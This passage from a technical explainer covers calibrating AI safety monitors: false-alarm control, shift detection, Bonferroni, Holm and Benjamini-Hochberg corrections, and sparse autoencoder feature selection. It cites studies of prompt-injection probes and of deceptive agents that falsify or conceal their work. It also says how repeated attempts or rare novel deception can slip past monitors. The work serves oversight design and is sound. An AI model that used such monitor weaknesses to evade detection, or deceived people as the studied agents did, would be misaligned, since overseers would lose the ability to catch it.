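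The guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrails against attackers who could submit up to 100 versions of an attack. When the guardrail used instructions from an ordinary optimizer, attackers succeeded 80% of the time within 40 attempts. When it used instructions calibrated to a 10% cap, they succeeded at most 7% of the time, even with 100 attempts. However, the calibrated instructions also blocked 42% of harmless documents, which partly explains why so few attacks succeeded.

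### Detecting a change and adapting to it

Operators can watch for signs that a calibration no longer applies. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a detector that compares a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, the detector caught the change and raised no false alarm on the matching unchanged traffic. Detection took about 40 prompts on average with the 100-score window. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on more varied traffic unless Leong recalibrated the detector.

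The simulated changes were much more obvious than the ones that matter most here. Leong's reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so the test was to detect a large increase in harmful prompts. If only one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a window of 200 conversations contains no dangerous ones about 98% of the time. A new form of deception could therefore evade the monitor without noticeably changing the overall scores.

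After detecting a change, Leong tried to repair the calibration by giving more weight to examples that resembled the new traffic. To calculate the weights, Leong trained another classifier to tell old traffic from new using each safety classifier's internal representations. For three of the four safety classifiers, this new classifier separated the two so completely that every calibration example got the minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. On one kind of change, compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised the share of cases in which the system's set of possible labels included the correct one, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. This repair comes with no guarantee. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test doesn't show whether reweighting could restore a cap on misses.

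*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which limits the average loss over a long period without assuming that future cases resemble past ones. Such methods make the system more cautious after a loss and less cautious when losses are rare. To control misses this way, an operator has to find them by following up unflagged cases, as breast screening programs do.

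## Agents with many steps and several detectors: the chance of any false alarm

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and a monitor that checks every step can raise a false alarm at any of them. Running several detectors adds more chances for a false alarm. If a single alarm stops the agent, the operator needs to know the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole task, which can be high even when the rate per step is low.

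### How false alarms accumulate over a task

Suppose a monitor flags each harmless step with probability p, independently of the other steps. It passes all n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the family-wise formula from the first section:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same arithmetic explains why about half of women screened every year have at least one false recall within ten years. The last row of the table uses 78 steps, the average length of the Qwen agent's honest runs in BashArena.

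| Harmless steps | 5% per step | 1% per step | 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 78 | 98% | 54% | 8% |

The steps of a real task aren't independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence:

p ≤ chance of at least one false alarm ≤ np

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over ten steps can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is lowest when false alarms always occur together. For example, a monitor might flag a file name that appears in every step of a few tasks and in no others. The chance is highest when no task has more than one false alarm. It then equals the per-step rate times the number of steps, an upper bound that is capped at 100%. Measuring more individual steps won't narrow the range, because the chance depends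 on how false alarms cluster within tasks.

Designers therefore have to decide whether to count false alarms per step or per task before they choose a threshold. If an alarm ends the whole task, they should count per task and calibrate the threshold on whole tasks. Otherwise they could accurately report a false positive rate of 1% per step for a monitor that interrupts half of all harmless tasks.

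Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, measured how far a per-step rule can exceed its target false alarm rate. In their experiments, a language model read an agent's work after each step and estimated the probability that the agent would reach the right answer. A false alarm meant stopping a run that would have succeeded. On HotpotQA, a set of research questions, they tried a simple rule that stopped a run whenever the estimate fell below 40%, which was meant to limit false alarms to 40%. The rule stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded.

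They also set a threshold on the worst score in each run, as Schirmer and colleagues do. This cut false alarms to 12%, but it also cut the share of failing runs caught from 84% to 36%. A third method did better by using the whole sequence of scores. After each step, it estimated how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run, divided by how likely they would be in a successful one, and it stopped the run when this ratio got too high. It caught 78% of failing runs with 31% false alarms. These monitors read text, but the method works with any score, including a probe's.

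### An audit of activation monitors in four settings

Gao applied the same reasoning to activation monitors. The audit used the highest harmless score in each unit to set thresholds that limit false alarms to 5% or 10% of harmless units with 95% confidence. In each setting, it compared an activation probe, a monitor that used only the visible text, and a joint monitor combining both. The table gives results for the joint monitor.

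| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit | Harmless units for calibration | AUROC | Detected at 5% limit | Detected at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether a message describes a high-stakes situation | Message | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusal prediction | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow an attacker's hidden instructions | Ten attempts at one task | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
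| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent's task will fail | Task template | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had decided in advance that a monitor should catch at least 80% of positive cases at both limits, but no monitor did. The 80% threshold was set for this project, and other operators might accept less. The activations still added useful information in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, the text monitor alone caught 38% of high-stakes inputs and 61% of refusals, much less than the joint monitor caught.

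The small calibration set probably explains part of the shortfall on high-stakes inputs. It had only 69 harmless messages, so the 5% threshold had to be as high as the highest harmless score. That threshold flagged only 0.7% of the harmless test messages, so a larger set might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more high-stakes inputs.

More calibration data wouldn't solve the problem for refusals, because the activation probe's scores for refused and accepted requests overlapped too much. Even without a safety margin for sampling error, the probe caught only 75% of refusals at the nominal 5% false-alarm limit. At the nominal 10% limit it caught 81%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 11.4%. Some test requests had appeared in the training data, but removing them barely changed the joint monitor's results.

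Gao then trained a refusal monitor to perform well at low false-alarm rates instead of across the whole ROC curve. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A designer who picked the monitor with the higher AUROC would have chosen the worse one for use at that limit. The method wasn't reliable, though, since a version trained for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

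### Ten attempts counted as one case

AgentDojo tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Gao's monitor read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after the agent received the hidden instructions and before it acted on them. The agent's behavior varies at random, so Gao ran each case ten times.

Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of a case's safe attempts, and a detection if it flagged any of the unsafe ones. Of 82 cases, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 included an unsafe one. The 31 cases with both kinds counted toward both rates.

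At the 10% limit, the activation probe raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases (18.7%) and the joint monitor in 15 (20%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probe would have raised false alarms in 14 or more only 0.17% of the time, so bad luck in choosing the threshold is an unlikely explanation. The agent and the type of attack were the same in both sets, but the users' tasks were different, which may have invalidated the calibration.

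At the 5% limit there were no false alarms, but the activation probe caught only two of the 38 cases and the joint monitor caught one. Another probe, which averaged activations over the agent's whole input, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how badly AUROC failed, because the 0.922 measures how well the probe ranked individual attempts, while catches were counted by case. Ranked by case, Gao's main activation probe had an AUROC of only 0.80.

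The number of attempts counted also affected the results. When Gao recalibrated the monitors using only the first attempt at each case, the text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% limit, compared with 5% when all ten attempts counted. The joint monitor caught 14% instead of 3%. Only 14 cases had an unsafe first attempt, so these figures are rough. At the 10% limit, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which one of the ten attempts Gao used.

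False alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. With only two false alarms, this could be chance, but a limit on the average rate wouldn't prevent false alarms from concentrating in one type of task.

### Too few independent tasks

In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in a web browser. Gao treated all runs based on the same task template as one unit, because they are too similar to count as independent evidence. That left 23 harmless units for calibration, but the formula in the previous section requires 29 for a 10% limit and 59 for a 5% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold. Without one, the monitor never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate was zero.

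Counting each browser action separately would have hidden the problem. The test runs alone contained 2,237 scored actions, but these came from a small number of templates. A designer who treated the actions as independent could have calculated a precise threshold, but its guarantee would have been invalid.

The audit has several limits. Gao had already seen results on the data for the first two settings. The two agent tests were new, but both narrowly missed the minimum size Gao had set, with 38 unsafe cases instead of 40 in AgentDojo and 28 harmless templates instead of 29 in ST-WebAgentBench. Both tests used one small model, and AgentDojo covered one type of attack. The ten-attempt unit suits a system that retries its tasks, but not one that runs each task once or stops at the first alarm. Gao also didn't choose the four settings at random, so we can't use the audit to estimate how often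 activation monitors fail in practice.

### Three probes for three kinds of deception

Running several detectors on the same step raises the chance of a false alarm, just as running one detector on several steps does. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday computer tasks, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures such as a corrupted file or a conflicting order from someone in authority. A language model then checked each agent's report to the user against the record of the agent's actions, looking for false claims (falsification), omission of known problems (concealment) and evasive wording (equivocation).

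The researchers trained a probe for each kind of deception. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed transcripts of other agents' work, so they could detect signs of deception in a transcript but not the internal state of the agent that wrote it. The table gives the share of deceptive Gemini runs the probes caught. The limit on false alarms applies to each neutral (non-deceptive) turn.

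| False-alarm limit per neutral turn | Falsification probe (37 deceptive runs) | Alarm from any of the three probes (39 deceptive runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% |

At the 2% false-alarm limit, the falsification probe caught 21 of 37 runs, while the combined alarm caught only 14 of 39. Adding a probe can't cancel another probe's alarm, so the combined alarm must have used stricter thresholds. The slightly different sets of runs can't explain the drop. If the 39 runs include the 37, the combined alarm would have caught at least 21 of the 39, or 54%, with an unchanged falsification threshold. The other two probes apparently accounted for some of the allowed false alarms, although nearly all the deceptive runs involved falsification.

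The limits also look less strict when we count false alarms per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 2% false alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of honest 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate would do so in 56%. The falsification probe's perfect detection at a 5% rate could therefore come with false alarms in more than half of honest runs.

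### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The *Bonferroni correction* divides a total false-alarm allowance of α equally among k tests, so each test may have a false positive rate of α/k. The chance that at least one test gives a false alarm is then at most the sum of the separate chances, k × α/k = α, whether or not the tests are independent.

If three probes share a 2% false-alarm allowance per turn equally, each is allowed 0.67%. If the operator instead wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a 16-turn run, the three probes make 48 tests, and each test is allowed about 0.104%. Leong describes the Šidák correction, which sets the rate per test at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), where α is the allowed chance of any false alarm and k is the number of tests. It is exact for independent tests, but here it raises the rate per test only to 0.107%.

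The shares don't have to be equal. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) describes a weighted version in which the designers can divide the allowance however they like, as long as the shares add up to no more than the total. If they expect mostly falsification, they could split a 2% allowance by giving the falsification probe 1.8% and the other two probes 0.1% each. They have to choose the shares before they see the results.

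*Holm's procedure* is a less strict way to keep the same guarantee. It uses the p-value of each score, which is the chance that a harmless case would score at least as high. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with α/k, the next smallest with α/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Suppose three detectors give p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.04, and the allowance α is 5%.

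| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Flag under Bonferroni | Holm limit | Flag under Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0167 | Yes | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.0167 | No | 0.025 | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.0167 | No | 0.05 | Yes |

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false flag at or below α. Suppose that m of the tests have nothing to detect. Until the procedure makes its first false flag, all m are undecided, so the limit can't be higher than α/m. The first false flag therefore requires one of the m p-values to fall below α/m, and the chance of that is at most m × α/m, which is α.

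Holm's procedure has no advantage over Bonferroni in a system that halts at any alarm. Both start with the same limit, so they raise at least one flag in exactly the same cases. After the first flag, Holm's procedure can flag more of the remaining tests, which is useful if each flag leads to its own response, for example if concealment and falsification go to different reviewers.

The procedure also needs all the p-values at once, but an agent's steps arrive one at a time. Hartog and Lei prove that a related method works when an operator checks after every step and can act on the strongest evidence so far. The method uses measures of evidence similar to the ratio in *E-valuator*. Hartog and Lei warn that these measures can be much less sensitive than ordinary p-values when the number of observations is fixed in advance.

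### What correlation between detectors changes

If detectors tend to give false alarms on the same cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than if they were independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated all six pairwise comparisons among four equally good language models, using tests that each had a 5% false positive rate. At least one test gave a false positive in 19.2% of simulations, compared with 26.5% if the tests had been independent. With the Bonferroni correction, the figure was 4.2%, so the correction was slightly stricter than necessary.

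If the system requires detectors to agree, correlation between their false alarms raises the combined false-alarm rate instead of lowering it, as with two-stage monitors. The table shows the combined rate for three detectors that each have a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Errors independent | Errors always on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector flags | 5.9% | 2% |
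| At least two detectors flag | 0.12% | 2% |

*VSCOUT* (2026), a method for finding outliers in complex data, raises an alarm when two of its four indicators do. Two of the indicators tend to be correlated, so the method checks the combined false-alarm rate on normal data instead of relying on the formula.

Operators of activation monitors can likewise put all the detectors' scores on a common scale, take the highest score from any detector at any step of each harmless task, and set one threshold on these maximums. They don't need to estimate correlations between detectors or steps, because the maximums already reflect them. The resulting false-alarm rate holds only as long as future tasks resemble the calibration tasks, as Gao's AgentDojo results illustrate.

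### A correction that two calibration runs couldn't support

The Bonferroni correction works only if each test has its intended false-alarm rate. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tried to detect damage to a small language model during further training by tracking five statistics of its activations. Testing each statistic for a rise and for a fall made ten tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%, each test could have a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%.

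Wang had three healthy training runs and tested on each in turn, after setting the thresholds on the other two. With two runs, the measured false-alarm rate of a test can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so nobody could confirm a rate of 0.5%. All three held-out runs caused a false alarm within 460 training steps.

The monitor also detected every damaged run within 60 steps. But measuring how well the model predicted a fixed set of texts was at least as fast in eight of nine comparisons and gave no false alarms. Wang concludes that the activation statistics can help identify the kind of damage but don't justify stopping training automatically. The experiment covered only training failures in one small model, but the same shortage of independent runs could affect a monitor for deception.

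### The case for limiting any false alarm

The family-wise error rate is the right error rate to limit when a single false alarm would trigger a rare and drastic response. Hartog and Lei give the example of clinical trials that compare several doses or outcomes, where one false positive could lead doctors to adopt an ineffective treatment. A comparable response for an AI system would be halting a training run or taking a model offline. If the chance of a needless halt is 5% a month, an operator can expect about one every 20 months.

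OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with a response of this kind. Activation classifiers check every token a model produces and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

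The family-wise rate matters for the pauses in such a system, but not for the first check on each token. Suppose the classifiers wrongly flag one token in a million. A training run that produces a billion tokens would then have about 1,000 false flags, which is acceptable if each one uses only some computing time, but would make training impossible if each one caused a pause. OpenAI's rule also puts the burden of proof on those who think an alarm is false, so a false alarm that is hard to disprove can cause a pause even after people have reviewed it.

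The operator must also choose a family of tests that matches the response. *TextSeal* (2026) detects watermarks in AI-written text by searching many passages of a document. It corrects for the number of passages, so the chance of wrongly accusing a human author stays below a chosen limit however long the document is. Grouping the tests by document makes sense because the accusation applies to the whole document. But if the limit is 1% and a university checks 10,000 human-written essays, it could still wrongly accuse about 100 students.

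### The case against it

For a large service, a family-wise limit can require a false positive rate too low to achieve or check. The first section's 5% limit over a million conversations required a rate of about one in 20 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 60 million harmless conversations with no false alarms, by the formula in the previous section.

As with the deception probes, reviewers would have to label the whole sample, because unreviewed traffic would contain some dangerous conversations and push the threshold too high. A first check that takes little compute reduces the labeling but not the traffic needed. If it forwards 1% of harmless conversations, reviewers have to label about 600,000 of those to calibrate the final check, but collecting them still takes 60 million conversations.

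The strict threshold would also miss most dangerous conversations. If the scores of harmless and dangerous conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 95% of dangerous conversations at a 1% false positive rate would catch only about 9% at a false positive rate of one in 20 million. In the example of a million conversations with 100 dangerous ones, the monitor would miss 91 of the 100 instead of 5.

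Current monitors are far from this standard. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors and found that 39% to 58% were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. If each alarm had halted a system, at least 200 halts would have been needless.

If a family-wise limit covers every conversation on a service, the threshold for flagging each one must become stricter as more people use the service, so the monitor becomes less likely to catch an attacker. This is hard to defend if a flag affects only one conversation, since the attack is just as harmful as before. It makes more sense if any flag can shut down the service for everyone, because each additional conversation adds to the risk of a needless shutdown.

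Operators can avoid such strict thresholds by reserving stronger responses for repeated flags. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action of a coding agent before it runs. A flag blocks only that action, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to asking the user to approve actions.

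Suppose this classifier wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, and an agent took 200 harmless actions in a session. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block would be 87%, but the chance of three in a row would be only about 0.02%. But false blocks probably cluster, because an agent that has just been blocked may try something similar. If half of all false blocks led directly to another, the chance of three in a row would rise to nearly 40%.

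## Choosing features and flags for review: controlling the false discovery rate

Under a family-wise limit, even one false flag counts as a failure. A team that reads flags by hand can accept some false ones if enough are real, so it may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags in a batch that are false. Designers can apply this limit when choosing which internal features to trust and which conversations to send to reviewers, but limiting the rate for features doesn't limit it for conversations.

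Suppose a monitor relies on a single sparse autoencoder feature that does respond to deception, and has the same error rates as the example monitor in the first section. The designers made no false discoveries when choosing features, but at that example's prevalence, about 99% of the monitor's flags are false. Designers could also keep the false discovery rate for conversations low with a monitor that uses irrelevant features, but it would catch almost nothing.

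### Choosing features with knockoffs

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, and some will match any set of labels by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried to separate real matches from chance ones in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, using 4,096 labeled sentences and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. If none of the features were related to sentiment, testing each one separately at the usual 5% level would still pass about 1,600 of them.

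The method needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. For each one he made a *knockoff*, an artificial feature designed, without using the labels, to have similar correlations with the other features. He trained a single classifier on the 512 originals and their 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero. Each feature's score W is the size of the original's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

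If a feature is irrelevant, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores of −t or lower therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have scores of t or higher. For a 10% target, the rule picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

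Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. At most 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower, because 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is just over 10%.

The 1 in the numerator means the rule selects either at least ten features or none. If only three features track some form of deception, the rule will usually select nothing, however clear their signal.

The false discovery rate guarantee limits the share of false discoveries to 10% on average over many repetitions, so the share in any one set can be higher. Enkhbayar nevertheless suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that imitate the original features well. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-curve distribution, but sparse autoencoder features are often exactly zero, so the 10% is only approximate. The experiment also used a single random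 seed, and another set of knockoffs might have led to a different selection.

### Whether the other 75% are noise

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because the rule limits only how many irrelevant features it selects, so the other 75% could include relevant features that it left out.

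Among the 383 features that the rule didn't select, 203 had positive scores and at most 180 had negative ones. Irrelevant features should split evenly between positive and negative scores, so some of the 383 may carry a weak signal, although a gap this small could be chance.

Redundant features can also fail the test, because it checks whether a feature adds information that the other 511 don't provide. If two features both respond to insults, the classifier may use only one, even though either would work alone. And a feature unrelated to sentiment may still represent something else, such as deception.

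The threshold rule depends on treating the most negative scores as due to chance, since irrelevant features produce large negative scores about as often as large positive ones. Enkhbayar's description of the features with the most negative scores as actively misleading conflicts with this.

### Rare features and features that do nothing

Keeping only the 512 most active features discarded more than 98% of the autoencoder's features before any test. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this may remove rare but important features. Those may be the features that matter most for a safety monitor.

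The ten top-ranked features show how severe the filter is. The least active of them had an average activation of 0.098 and was active on 6.5% of inputs, so its average strength when active was about 1.5. A feature active on one input in 10,000 would need a strength of about 980 to reach the same average, and none of the ten had a strength above about 3. Designers could avoid the problem by ranking features on a dataset where half the examples are dangerous, but they would need enough dangerous examples.

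A genuine association also doesn't show that a feature influences the model's behavior. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this on four language models, each paired with a sparse autoencoder. In one example, Gemma-2-9B had a 34.9% probability of completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

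Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how removing a feature changes a model's output. One used a linear probe's weight, which reflects how the feature varies with the output across ordinary prompts. The other used the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in only 17–35%. The probe did worse than a coin flip partly because it often predicted no change, which the researchers counted as an error. The probe read only the last token, while many features were active earlier in the prompt.

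A monitor only reads features, so a reliable association between a feature and dangerous behavior is enough for raising flags. Designers who plan to respond to a flag by turning the feature down also need evidence that the feature causes the behavior. They can get it by changing the feature and observing the result, as Anthropic did with the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

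The standard method for flags comes from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995). Like Holm's procedure, it starts from a p-value for each conversation. With m conversations and a target false discovery rate of q, the operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with the limit i × q/m. The operator then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that conversation and all those ranked before it.

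The p-values can come from a calibration set of n harmless conversations. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use the formula

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The table applies both steps to ten new conversations, with 999 harmless ones for calibration and a 10% target.

| Rank | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Limit | Flag |
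|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 14 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 33 | 0.034 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 37 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 119 | 0.120 | 0.05 | No |
| 6–10 | 200 or more | Over 0.2 | 0.06–0.10 | No |

The operator flags the third conversation, even though it exceeds its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit. If all ten conversations were harmless, a cutoff of 0.04 would produce 0.4 false flags on average, which is 10% of the four flags raised. The procedure uses the loosest cutoff that keeps this ratio within the target. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections would flag only the first conversation.

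Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the gain with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The p-value for a reduction in deaths was 0.0095, the fourth smallest of the 15. It exceeded the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but was within the new procedure's limit of 0.0133 for that rank.

Their proof assumes that the p-values of harmless cases are independent, but conformal p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually high scores, every new conversation looks less suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate within the target despite this dependence, but only on average over calibration sets.

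The procedure doesn't always limit the share of flags that are false. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applies a version of it to several scores for the same answer. If the answer is sound, any flag is false, so the method limits the false-alarm rate for sound answers. The share of flagged answers that are sound still depends on how common hallucinations are.

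### How many harmless examples the procedure needs

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 conversations with a 10% target for the false discovery rate and hopes to flag ten. The limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 10 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.0001. A conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless calibration examples, so the operator needs at least 9,999 of them. With exactly that many, all ten conversations have to score higher than every calibration example.

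Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb for the number of harmless examples:

n = m / (q × k)

Here k is the number of detectable cases. Once n reached roughly this size in their simulations, the procedure performed about as well as if the distribution of harmless scores were known exactly. The rule gives an n of 10,000 for ten detectable conversations and 100,000 for one, so the operator needs more harmless data when the danger is rarer.

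With a calibration set of the minimum size, 9,999 examples, the false positive rate can also miss its target by chance. If the cutoff is the highest score in the set, the true rate is more than twice the intended 0.01% for about 14% of such sets. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values, with a guarantee that holds for at least 90% of calibration sets, or another chosen share. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 1/n to 4.6/n, so the same ten flags would require about 46,000 examples.

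The calibration examples must also be harmless. As with the deception probes, dangerous conversations in an unreviewed calibration set would make the cutoff too strict, and here the procedure might flag nothing. Reviewers don't have to read the whole set, because only the highest scores affect the smallest p-values. Reading the top 200 conversations and removing the dangerous ones would take about 33 hours and fix most of the problem.

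### The case for controlling this rate

A reviewer can use the false discovery rate to estimate how many flags are worth reading. Benjamini and Hochberg recommended controlling it in screening because too many false leads burden the follow-up stage. Bates and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where someone has to review each flagged transaction and perhaps contact the customer. WHO limits the same kind of error by requiring that at least 99% of HIV diagnoses be correct. Fewer false flags may also help reviewers stay alert.

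The procedure doesn't need an estimate of prevalence, because it uses the number of high scores in the batch. If attacks become more common, the limit for the last flag rises and the monitor catches a larger share of them. If traffic and attacks both increase tenfold, the cutoff stays about the same, whereas a family-wise limit would make it stricter.

Choosing the target is the hard part. The next table uses the million conversations from the first section, 100 of them dangerous, and the bell-curve model of the monitor's scores from the previous section.

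| Allowed share of false flags | Dangerous conversations caught | False flags | Review time at ten minutes per flag | False alarms equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 6 hours | 0.45 |
| 50% | 54 | 54 | 18 hours | 6 |
| 90% | 78 | 703 | 130 hours | 82 |
| 99% | 95 | 9,379 | 1,579 hours | 2,350 |

The last column applies the cost rule from the section on HIV testing to a conversation exactly at the cutoff. A 10% target is best only if a false alarm is about twice as bad as a miss, and few operators would agree that it is when a false alarm wastes ten minutes. Although 10% is a common target in statistics, a monitor for rare dangers may need to allow a false discovery rate of 90% or more.

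Craiu and Sun (2008), in *Choosing the Lesser Evil*, make a similar point with 1,000 tests, 100 of which have a real effect to find. At a 5% false discovery rate target, an analysis might make 20 discoveries and miss 81 of the 100 effects. Raising the target to 10% might give 80 discoveries and 28 misses. They recommend checking both error rates before choosing a target.

### Quiet batches and borderline flags

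The most obvious weakness of the false discovery rate is that a monitor can meet any target by flagging nothing, since a batch with no flags counts as having a false share of zero. Benjamini and Hochberg needed this convention because when every case is harmless, every flag is false. If the average covered only batches with flags, it would then be 100% for any procedure that ever raises one.

The convention causes trouble when batches are small and danger is rare. Suppose the operator splits the million conversations into batches of 1,000 and applies a 10% target to each. About 90% of the batches contain nothing dangerous, and roughly nine in ten of those raise no flags, so their false discovery rate is about 10%. Across all batches, the monitor from the table raises at least 100 false flags and about 60 true ones. More than 60% of the flags are therefore false, even though every batch meets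 the target. Larger batches solve this, but reviewers wait longer for their flags.

The target false discovery rate is also only an average, so a single batch of flags can exceed it. If ten flags each have an independent 10% chance of being false, three or more are false about 7% of the time. *Exceedance Control of the False Discovery Proportion* (Genovese and Wasserman, 2004) instead limits the probability that the false share exceeds a chosen level. This suits an operator who can't tolerate a batch with too many false flags, though it generally requires a stricter cutoff.

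*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) objects to using the false discovery rate where most effects are absent. It argues that the rate was designed for fields like genomics, where researchers expect many real effects. When about 70% of the tested effects are null, a larger share of the extra discoveries it allows are false. In monitoring, far more than 70% of conversations are harmless. The procedure sets a stricter cutoff to keep the average share of false flags within the target, but borderline flags are more likely to be false than the average flag. In the first row of the table above, a conversation exactly at the cutoff has a 31% chance of being harmless. That hardly matters if a false flag wastes ten minutes, but it would matter if each one closed a user's account.

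### Easy flags that hide false ones

A low overall false discovery rate can also hide a high rate for one kind of danger. Suppose a monitor raises 900 flags for crude malware requests, all correct, and 100 flags for deception, 90 of them false. The monitor meets a 10% target because 9% of all its flags are false, but a reviewer who handles deception will find that 90% of the flags are wrong.

In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) found this effect in brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others. Researchers had compared the two groups at 15,443 locations.

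| Analysis at a 10% target | Discoveries in the front half | Discoveries in the back half |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves together | 189 | 9 |
| Each half separately | 281 | 0 |

The many strong results in the front half made the shared cutoff looser than the back half would have had on its own, so nine doubtful results there passed. The same cutoff was stricter than the front half would have had on its own, so the front half lost 92 discoveries.

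One response is to control the rate separately for each category of danger. Efron argues that this barely weakens overall control, because if about 10% of the flags in each category are false, about 10% of all flags are false too. But as with the small batches above, false flags from categories with very few flags can add up.

Controlling the false discovery rate separately for each group also requires calibrating each group's scores separately. Efron found that all the scores in one region of the brain were shifted upward. When he compared the 1,956 locations there with the region's own typical scores, none stood out. A misuse monitor has the same problem with harmless security questions, which Google's probe flagged far more often than ordinary prompts. Many of these questions would look suspicious when compared with ordinary prompts, so it is fairer to compare them with other harmless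 security questions, but the operator then needs thousands of those.

For categories with too little data, Efron adjusts the combined rate:

false share in category = overall false share × (category's share of false flags / category's share of all flags)

In the example, deception accounts for all of the false flags and 10% of all flags, so 9% × 1/0.1, or 90%, of the deception flags are false. Before anyone reviews the flags, the operator has to estimate what share of all false flags falls in the category. Efron estimated this share for a group of 82 locations by assuming that cases with no real effect had the same distribution of scores inside and outside the group. That assumption would fail for security questions.

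### Reporting what the monitor left unflagged

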